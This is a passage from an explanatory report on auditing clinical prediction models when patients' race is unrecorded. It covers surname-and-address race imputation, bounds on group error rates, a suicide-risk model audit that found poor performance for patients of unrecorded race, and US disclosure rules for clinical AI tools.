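where p is a patient's probability of belonging to g. With the surname and address alone, Marsh would count as 0.55 of an Asian patient and 0.42 of a White one. The alternative is to assign each patient to the likeliest group, or to any group whose probability passes a threshold.

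In the American Family Cohort, Gosciak and colleagues found that BIFSG had an AUROC of 0.936 for identifying Hispanic patients but only 0.675 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The surname table helps explain the difference. About 93% of people named Lopez are Hispanic, whereas people named Smith are 71% White, 23% Black and 1% American Indian or Alaska Native.

### Why accurate guesses can give the wrong gap

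Even perfectly calibrated probabilities of group membership can produce a wrong comparison between groups. Suppose two neighbourhoods are the same size. Group A makes up 80% of the first and 20% of the second, and group B makes up the rest. The auditor knows these shares exactly, but surnames don't help identify which group a person belongs to.

| | True gap, B minus A | Weighted estimate | Everyone assigned to the likelier group |
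|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of A and 20% of B have the disease in both places | 10 points | 3.6 points | 6 points |
| 10% of everyone in the first place and 20% in the second have it | 6 points | 6 points | 10 points |

In the first row, the weighted method gives every resident of a neighbourhood the same split between groups, so it counts some of B's extra disease toward the other group. In the second row, disease depends only on where people live, so the weighted estimate is exactly right. Assigning everyone to the more likely group understates the gap in the first row and overstates it in the second.

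Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived the general rule. With two groups and a large sample, the error in the weighted rate for group g is

−(average covariance between having the disease and belonging to g, among people with the same name and place) / (share of people in g).

In the first row, the covariance for B within each neighbourhood is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016. Dividing by B's share of the population, 0.5, gives an error of −3.2 points, which turns B's true 20% into 16.8%. A's error is +3.2 points, which turns its true 10% into 13.2%. Adding patients doesn't reduce these errors, because the sample size doesn't appear in the rule. Chen and colleagues also confirmed on mortgage data that hard assignment tends to exaggerate gaps by an amount that depends heavily on the threshold.

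Guessing race can greatly shrink the measured gap between groups. McCartan and colleagues tested the methods on North Carolina's voter file, which includes each voter's self-reported race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered as Democrats, but the most popular BISG method estimated the gap at 24.1 points.

Their own method, BIRDiE, uses the same probabilities and got 48.5 points. It relies on differences between surnames. Suppose that, in one neighbourhood, 12% of people whose surnames make them 20% likely to be in group B have a disease, and 18% of those whose surnames make them 80% likely. The rate rises by one point for every ten points of probability, so extending the line to 0% and 100% gives rates of 10% for A and 20% for B. (BIRDiE fits a fuller statistical model, but this is the basic idea.)

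The extrapolation works only if surnames are unrelated to the disease among people of the same race in the same place. This assumption will sometimes fail in medicine. Asthma is about twice as common among Pacific Islanders as among Asian patients in the American Family Cohort. If an auditor merges the two groups, as the census name tables do, a surname can still be evidence of which group a person belongs to, and therefore of their risk. McCartan and colleagues offer a correction for cases where other data link names to narrower groups. A newer variant, *ℓBISG* (2026), replaces the frequency table with lists of names associated with each group, and performed as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina. This could in principle help with groups that have no table of their own.

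Gosciak and colleagues tried BIFSG as a remedy for late labels. It brought the groups' rates closer to the final ones for all six outcomes, but significantly improved estimates of the gaps between groups for only three. It often overestimated rates for minority groups but never for White patients, possibly because the patients without labels were mostly White and sicker than average, and BIFSG counted each of them as a small fraction of a patient in every minority group.

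### Predicting race from the whole record

Hospital records contain far more than names and addresses. If illness, insurance and language all differ by race, a computer might be able to infer a patient's race from the rest of the record. Lawyers and computer scientists worry that a model could then treat patients differently by race even after someone deleted the race field. The same inference could help an auditor fill in missing race labels.

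Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested the idea on the American Family Cohort, which then had 7.7 million patients. They kept the 5.18 million who had a surname and a single recorded race, trained random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on 80% of them, and tested the forests on the rest. The first forest received only the name and place probabilities that BIFSG uses. Its average AUROC across five racial groups was 0.912, compared with 0.861 for BIFSG.

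The team then added more than 1,000 other facts about each patient, including age, insurance, smoking, visits, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures. These hardly helped. With Asian patients and Pacific Islanders now in separate groups, the average AUROC rose only from 0.893 to 0.907. This is the share of each group that the forests correctly identified:

| Group | Names and place only | Everything |
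|---|---|---|
| White | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| Hispanic | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Asian | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| Black | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| Pacific Islander | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 3.7% | 7.3% |

The result is reassuring about hidden racial information in this kind of record, but it doesn't extend to all medical data. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which models identified patients' race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. A model can also perform worse for one group without being able to identify race with certainty.

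The first forest identified only 3.7% of American Indian and Alaska Native patients, compared with 5.1% for BIFSG, although the paper says that the forest beat BIFSG on every measure for every group. The forest was correct much more often when it assigned that label (75% of the time compared with 24%), but an auditor who used its labels would have almost nobody left in the group.

Weighted rates use the probabilities instead of the labels, so they can be informative even when the labels are not. Cheng and colleagues compared these rates with those by recorded race. The last column comes from a forest that used every variable except diagnoses and procedures.

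| | Recorded race | BIFSG | Forest, names and place | Forest, more of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, Asian | 6.9% | – | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Asthma, Pacific Islander | 13.6% | – | 15.9% | 15.8% |
| Asthma, both together | 7.5% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Obesity, Asian | 8.4% | – | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Obesity, Pacific Islander | 17.0% | – | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Obesity, both together | 9.3% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

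Conventional BIFSG can't separate the two groups, so it misses a large difference that both forests detect. But the forests' estimates of the size of a difference are unreliable. The forest that used more of the record estimated a 6.7-point gap in asthma as 9.4 points, and an 8.5-point gap in obesity as 7.9.

The recorded labels are a weak standard here too. Most patients whom these practices recorded as Pacific Islanders had a different label in the census, so some of the forest's guesses that were counted as mistakes may have been correct. The test also included only patients with a recorded race, but an auditor needs guesses for patients without one. A forest trained on labelled patients may do worse on unlabelled ones, because the two groups differ in both race and health.

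### A range of possible gaps

Since the true race is unknown, an auditor can report how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the conclusion. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) develops such a sensitivity analysis for a model's error rates. It estimates a group's false negative rate by summing p, the guessed probability that a patient belongs to the group, over the cases the model missed and dividing by the sum of p over all cases. The error in this estimate depends mainly on two unknowns, the average error in p among the missed cases and the average among those the model caught.

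Suppose a model misses 400 of 1,000 cases. The probabilities for group B add up to 60 among the missed cases and 100 among the others, so the weighted rate is 60/160, or 37.5%. Now suppose that each of these totals could be wrong by 20%:

| True number of B's cases | Missed | Caught | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both totals 20% too low | 72 | 120 | 37.5% |
| Missed too low, caught too high | 72 | 80 | 47.4% |
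| Missed too high, caught too low | 48 | 120 | 28.6% |

As with unseen readmissions, an undercount does no harm to the error rate if it is the same for caught and missed cases.

The team applied the method to a version of SCORE, a tool that helps doctors decide which women need a bone density scan for osteoporosis. They built this version from older women's Medicare claims to predict an osteoporosis diagnosis within six months of a fracture, and tested it on 100,000 records. Assuming that errors in guessing race were unrelated to errors in predicting osteoporosis, some differences in false positive rates between groups remained even when the group totals were far from correct. In the worst case, with the two kinds of error perfectly correlated and totals wrong by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the audit could not show which group had the higher false positive rate. With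 errors of the size seen for a modified BIFSG in health insurance data, the bias was small under either assumption about how the errors were related.

Wastvedt and colleagues think errors in the guessed race are probably unrelated to osteoporosis, since they see no reason why women with the condition should have names unusual for their race or live where their race is a minority. That is reasonable for names but less convincing for addresses. BISG tends to underestimate the probability that a Black woman in a mostly White neighbourhood is Black. If women there also have easier access to scans, their osteoporosis is more likely to be recorded in the claims, and the model may work differently for them. The analysis left out Asian and Pacific Islander women and multiracial women because the team could not find good osteoporosis prevalence figures for those groups. In their simulations, chance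 usually mattered more than bias in the guesses, so a wide range for the smallest groups may simply reflect a lack of patients.

### Whether to guess at all

The best argument for imputation is that the alternatives also involve assumptions. Leaving out the 41% of patients without a label assumes that they resemble the labelled patients, and the replay showed that they did not. Cheng and colleagues add that some organisations must measure racial gaps but have no record of anyone's race. US regulators used BISG in a case that ended in a $98 million fine for a car lender, although critics objected that the method overstated the gaps.

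Gosciak and colleagues also warn that, however accurate the guesses are, assigning people to racial categories by formula can make those categories seem more natural than they are, and so help to entrench the inequalities that the audit is meant to reveal. Both teams therefore consider guessed race far harder to justify in medical decisions than in measuring gaps between groups. A hospital could keep the two uses separate by storing the probabilities in the audit file and not in the patient's record, where a clinician might mistake a guess for the patient's own answer.

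Imputing race raises a problem of consent, because a patient who declined to state a race may not want a computer to infer one. An auditor could respect that by leaving such patients out of the imputation, but in an OMOP warehouse the auditor may have to go back to the original wording of the race entry to distinguish patients who declined from those who were never asked. Imputation also requires names and addresses, so it has to happen before the hospital removes identifiers, and researchers who receive only the de-identified data can't check the result.

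For these reasons, Gosciak and colleagues would rather see hospitals collect race sooner and more reliably. Until then, hospitals can use late labels to judge how far to trust the guesses. A hospital can save its estimates for every unlabelled patient at the end of a quarter, then compare them a year later with the labels that have arrived. This would test the method on patients who really were missing a label, but not on those who never give one.

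## Audits with an unknown group: suicide-risk models and three Stanford models

An auditor can drop the patients who have no race label, merge them into "other", report them as a group of their own, impute their race, or calculate the range of results that the missing labels allow. The choice can change which group a model seems to serve worst. In this invented audit, 210 patients had the outcome, and the model had flagged 116 of them:

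| | Patients with the outcome | Flagged | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Group B | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Other | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Unknown | 50 | 20 | 40% |

These are the sensitivities (true positive rates) that each choice would produce:

| Choice | A | B | Other | Unknown | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 60% | 50% | 80% | – | The model catches unlabelled members of a group as often as labelled ones |
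| Merge into "other" | 60% | 50% | 51% | – | The same for A and B, and one figure can describe everyone in the merged group |
| Report separately | 60% | 50% | 80% | 40% | The same as dropping for A, B and "other", but nothing for the unknown group |
| Impute as 60% A and 40% B | 55% | 47% | 80% | – | Those shares are right among both flagged and missed patients |
| Bound | 46–67% | 29–67% | 32–90% | – | The counts and the existing labels are right |

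Merging is the most misleading option here, because it combines the best-served and worst-served groups into one with a middling sensitivity of 51%. Dropping the unknown patients also makes the model look better overall, raising its sensitivity from 55% to 60%. Reporting the unknown group in a separate row does not change the figures for A and B, so an auditor still needs imputation or bounds to compare the racial groups.

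### How to calculate the bounds

Every flagged patient who turns out to belong to group A raises its sensitivity, and every missed patient lowers it. The lowest possible figure therefore comes from giving A all 30 missed patients in the unknown group and none of the 20 flagged ones, which makes 60/130, or 46%. The highest comes from doing the opposite, which makes 80/120, or 67%. In general,

lowest = F / (E + U − K) and highest = (F + K) / (E + K),

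where E is the number of patients in the group who had the outcome, F is how many of them the model flagged, and U and K are the same two counts for the unknown group.

Different patients would lower A to 46% and raise B to 67%, so both could happen at once. A's measured lead over B is 10 points, but the true difference could be a lead of 38 points or a deficit of about 20. Smaller groups have wider bounds because the same unknown patients can change their results more.

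Outside information narrows the range, even if it doesn't reveal each patient's group. Suppose linked census records showed that 40 of the 50 unknown patients with the outcome belong to A and 10 to B. A's sensitivity would then be between 50% and 57%, and B's between 40% and 60%, so A's could be anywhere from 17 points higher than B's to 10 points lower. The auditor still couldn't say which group the model works better for. Accounting for chance would widen these ranges further.

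### The suicide models that failed patients of unknown race

In 2021 Yates Coley of Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, and colleagues published an audit in *JAMA Psychiatry* that kept patients whose race and ethnicity were not recorded as a separate group. They used nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients of seven health systems from 2009 to 2017. After 3,143 of the visits, the patient died by suicide within 90 days. 768 people made these visits, as some of them had several appointments in their last three months.

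The team trained a logistic regression and a random forest on half the patients and tested them on the other half. According to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021), the inputs included age, sex, race, diagnoses, psychiatric drugs, earlier suicide attempts, earlier mental health care and answers to a depression questionnaire.

| Group | Visits in the test half | Visits followed by suicide (both halves) | Per 10,000 visits | AUROC, regression | AUROC, forest |
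|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,031,135 | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 1,664,166 | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Black | 578,508 | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| Asian | 313,011 | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 48,025 | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Unrecorded | 274,702 | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

Patients of unrecorded race had the highest suicide rate, and both models ranked their risk poorly. If a clinic followed up the 10% of visits with the highest predicted risk, the regression would catch 62.2% of the visits followed by suicide among White patients, 27.5% among patients of unrecorded race and 10.0% among Black patients. The forest would catch 52.8%, 29.3% and 6.7%, respectively.

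The low figures for Black patients and for patients of unrecorded race probably have different causes. The regression ranked Black patients fairly well against one another, but their recorded suicide rate was about a fifth of the White rate, so few of them reached the threshold used for everyone. Women veterans' kidney injuries were harder to catch for a similar reason. The percentages are also consistent with 3 and 2 visits out of only 30. Low risk can't explain the result for the unrecorded group, because a good model would place more of their visits above the threshold than of any other group's.

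Chance can't easily explain this gap either. The published 95% interval for the regression's 27.5% runs from 21% to 35%, about what treating every visit as independent would give. At four visits per death, the test half had roughly 40 people of unrecorded race who died. If the model either flagged all of a person's visits or missed them all, the interval would be about 13% to 42%. The same adjustment gives 56% to 68% for White patients, so the two intervals still don't overlap.

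### Why the unknown group fared badly

Coley offers a partial explanation in an interview, *Suicide prediction models exacerbate racial disparities in health care*. Patients without a recorded race had fewer of the common risk factors on record. Most of the models' inputs come from mental health care, so a person in great distress who has had little of that care has a record much like that of a person at low risk. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, asked in Psychiatric News whether these patients distrust the health system or have so few encounters that nobody records their race.

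*Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk* found a similar pattern without dividing patients by race label. It grouped 4,810 veterans who had died by suicide according to the risk a model had assigned them. Only 452 had been in the high-risk group, and the 2,209 in the low-risk group had more missing data than those rated at higher risk.

A marker for the missing label, like the markers for missing laboratory tests, would be of limited help here. In a simple regression, it would push more of the group's visits past the threshold, which would also add false alarms. It would not improve the ranking within the group, which requires better information about each person.

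The suicide rate among patients of unknown race may have looked higher than it was because staff recorded some patients' race at later visits. Suppose 10,000 new patients arrive without a race label and 10 of them die by suicide within 90 days. If staff later record the race of 80% of the survivors, the final data will contain 2,008 patients of unknown race, 10 of whom died. Their rate will appear to be about 50 per 10,000 instead of 10, because the people who died never had another visit when staff could ask. This would have affected Coley's data if the team used each patient's race as recorded at the end of the study. An auditor can avoid the problem by using the label recorded on the day of the prediction.

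### What dropping or merging the group would have hidden

Patients whose race was not recorded made about 4% of the visits in the study but 10% of the visits followed by suicide. If Coley's team had dropped these patients, it would still have found problems for Black and American Indian patients, but it would have left out the group with the highest recorded suicide rate.

Merging patients of unrecorded race with other groups could have hidden them almost as well. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, which evaluates another model, gives a single result for everyone not recorded as White or Black. In Coley's data, such a category would have combined patients of unrecorded race with Hispanic patients, for whom the regression worked best. Patients of unrecorded race would have contributed about an eighth of the category's visits and a third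 of its visits followed by suicide.

The missing race labels could, in principle, also have created the gap between Black and White patients. The test half probably had about 1,070 visits followed by suicide among White patients, 160 among patients of unrecorded race and 30 among Black patients, so the unrecorded group is about five times as large as the known Black group. With no assumptions about the missing labels, the regression's sensitivity is between 56% and 64% for White patients and between 2% and 64% for Black patients.

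That would require Black patients to make up most of the people the model flagged in the unknown group, which is very unlikely. If at most 16 of the 160 visits belonged to Black patients, the highest possible sensitivity for them would be 41%, still well below the lowest possible figure for White patients. A rough limit on the makeup of the unknown group is enough to support the direction of this gap, though its size remains uncertain.

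### From predicting deaths to predicting attempts

Several health systems were already using suicide models when the audit appeared. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) explains that the models in clinical use at Kaiser Permanente predict suicide attempts or self-harm rather than deaths. An audit of the model used in Washington found no racial or ethnic disparities in its performance.

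Two years later, Santiago Papini and colleagues tested a model for predicting suicide attempts on 1.4 million mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. The AUROC was 0.85 and varied little between groups, which explains Healio's headline, *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023). But at a threshold that left 99% of visits without a later attempt unflagged, sensitivity ranged from 38% for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders to 7% for patients of "other/unreported" race. Because that category combines patients who gave an unusual answer with patients who gave none, we can't tell whether the model performed poorly for one group or both.

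This category also had the lowest rate of attempts, 4.6 per 1,000 visits, whereas patients of unrecorded race had the highest rate of deaths in Coley's study. The contrast might come from merging, or from differences between the health systems. However, a similar contrast appears in data from the seven systems that Coley studied. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) used 25.8 million visits and reported attempt rates for every known racial group. It gave no rate for the 3.2% of specialist visits without a recorded race, but the other rates imply that the missing rate was probably no higher than the overall 65 per 10,000. In Coley's largely overlapping data, the death rate for these patients was more than twice the White rate.

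Part of the difference may be real. In the same data, men had fewer recorded attempts than women but died by suicide more than twice as often, so a mostly male group would show this pattern. But men had 3.6 deaths per 10,000 visits and the unrecorded group had 5.7, so sex alone can't explain the difference.

The other likely reason is that deaths are recorded more completely than nonfatal attempts. Shortreed and colleagues took deaths from state death records but nonfatal attempts from health records. Someone who avoids doctors might survive an attempt without seeking treatment, and the health system would then count a "low risk" prediction from an earlier visit as correct. A model for attempts could therefore pass an audit in the same group where a model for deaths fails. Health systems that use models for attempts should also check them against deaths, even though there are far fewer deaths.

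The small number of deaths limits what any such audit can show. Coley's AUROC of 0.599 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients came from about ten visits in the test half. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports a sensitivity of zero for Black patients in some tests, but one of its test sets had only one Black patient with an attempt and another had twelve.

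A larger study of an American Indian population had more encouraging results. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024), conducted with the White Mountain Apache Tribe, tested models from the research network behind Coley's study. The primary care versions had an AUROC of 0.81 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths within 90 days. Coley audited different models, so these results don't overturn the 2021 result, but they suggest that such models can work in this population.

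The team took suicide deaths from the tribe's own surveillance system. Of the 36 people who died, only 18 had a recent clinic contact at which staff could reasonably have intervened. No model could have flagged the other 18, and an audit that counts visits leaves them out. The study also couldn't assess patients of unknown race, because it combined them with all the non-Native patients, among whom only one person attempted suicide or died.

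### Asking people at Stanford who might be harmed

Even complete race labels would reveal only some of the patients whom a model serves badly. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI from 2020 to 2024 to see which groups researchers compare:

| Characteristic | Studies using it |
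|---|---|
| Sex | 49 (67%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 47 (64%) |
| Age | 26 (36%) |
| Insurance | 6 (8%) |
| Income | 5 (7%) |
| Any clinical characteristic | 10 (14%) |
| Scanner or hospital | 4 (5%) |

No study compared patients by disability or English proficiency. The search covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so these shares may not hold for all fairness research. Mahamadou and colleagues also cite an audit of a breast cancer screening system that performed similarly across race, ethnicity and age groups but worse for some kinds of images and tumours.

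The team then looked at three tools that Stanford Health Care was considering. Their method needs no group labels at the start. They interviewed 28 people, including patients, clinicians and developers, and asked whom each tool might be more likely to harm. The answers produced 11 groups.

LabAlert predicts when a patient's next laboratory result will be stable, so that doctors can skip the test. One clinician worried about patients with a high risk of bleeding, such as those on blood thinners or chemotherapy. Their results can look stable just before they need close monitoring, so a mistaken alert could be dangerous. Another mentioned dialysis patients, whose results fluctuate so much that the tool might never send an alert, so they would keep having unnecessary blood tests. An auditor would need to count wrong alerts for patients at risk of bleeding and missing alerts for those on dialysis,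 and an audit by race would be unlikely to reveal the need for either check.

HeartRead uses electrocardiograms to find people who may have a rare thickening of the heart muscle. A developer pointed out that healthy young Black athletes can have electrocardiogram patterns that would suggest the disease in someone of northern European descent. An audit of Black patients as a whole could miss this problem because few of them are young athletes.

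SendOff predicts readmission within 30 days so that staff can offer older patients help after discharge. Interviewees raised concerns about people with limited English, people who are poor or homeless, and people who usually get their care outside Stanford. The last group is hard to audit because their readmissions may well be at other hospitals, where Stanford's records would miss them.

People expect these groups to be at risk, but the study did not measure the tools' errors for them. The evidence is strongest for SendOff, because a developer said that earlier versions had performed worse for patients with diabetes, mental illness, frailty or weak immune systems. Interviews can also miss people whom no participant thinks of, and patients who volunteer for a hospital's advisory programme may differ from those who have the least contact with the hospital.

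After someone names a group, the auditor still has to find its members in the data. Procedure codes and prescriptions identify dialysis patients, but Mahamadou and colleagues note that routine records don't reliably show who has limited English or unstable housing. An audit by language will therefore have its own unknown group, and the hospital will face the same five choices. The team recommends recording details such as interpreter use, which would help, though a blank entry could mean either that the patient speaks English or that nobody called an interpreter.

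### Broad race labels that hide smaller groups

Patients with a race label can also be partly unknown, because a label such as "Asian" combines many distinct groups. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) tested five risk scores on 418,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel, the hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data. They divided four broad groups into 26 smaller ones, such as Chinese, Cape Verdean and Puerto Rican. The scores predicted hospital admission, either death or transfer to intensive care, and return to the emergency department within three days.

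Performance often varied more within a broad group than between the broad groups. Predictions of hospital admission were worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadoran patients. Predictions for Brazilian patients were worse than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. In all 12 combinations of outcome and broad group, the machine learning models had a significantly different false positive rate for at least one smaller group than for its broad group, even after a strict correction for the number of tests.

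Many patients gave only the broad label, including those in 39% of visits by Asian patients and 92% of visits by White patients. Movva and colleagues treated these patients as a separate group within each race, which is the same as reporting an unknown group for each race. But the four broad groups contain about 183,000 of the study's 201,000 patients. The remaining 9%, who presumably include people of unknown race, are not in any of these comparisons.

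Finer labels also leave fewer patients in each group. Korean patients made 774 visits. If about 3% of those visits were followed by a return within three days, as in the whole dataset, the false negative rate for this group would be based on only about 23 cases, and its 95% interval could extend 20 percentage points in each direction. An auditor should report the smaller groups with their intervals and should not treat a wide interval as evidence that there is no gap.

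Combining race with other characteristics can also reveal gaps. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts*, a study at Mass General Brigham, found limited evidence of disparities by race or ethnicity alone. But among 1.2 million general outpatients, the models performed better on every measure for White men than for White or Hispanic women.

### What US rules ask about race data

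US regulations don't specify which of these methods auditors should use. As issued in 2024, 45 CFR 92.210 bans health care providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. This second duty would cover Coley's models because race was an input. It would not cover a model without any of these inputs, even if the model failed most patients of unknown race, although the general ban would still apply.

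The health IT transparency rule from ONC (2024), the federal office that oversees the certification of health record software, applies to developers instead. They must disclose 31 "source attributes" describing how they built, tested and maintain each predictive tool they supply with certified software (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). These include how well the training data represent different demographic groups and how the developer assessed fairness. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. The disclosures could help a hospital notice that a developer had tested a tool on very few patients like its own, but a developer could probably complete them without reporting results for patients of unknown race.

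A proposed rule called HTI-5 would remove these "model card" requirements entirely, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary from ASTP/ONC, the same office under its newer name. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. HTI-5 was still a proposal in August 2026, and developers must keep making the disclosures unless a final version takes effect. The change for decision tools would start on the day the final rule takes effect, according to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, though some other changes would wait until January 2027.
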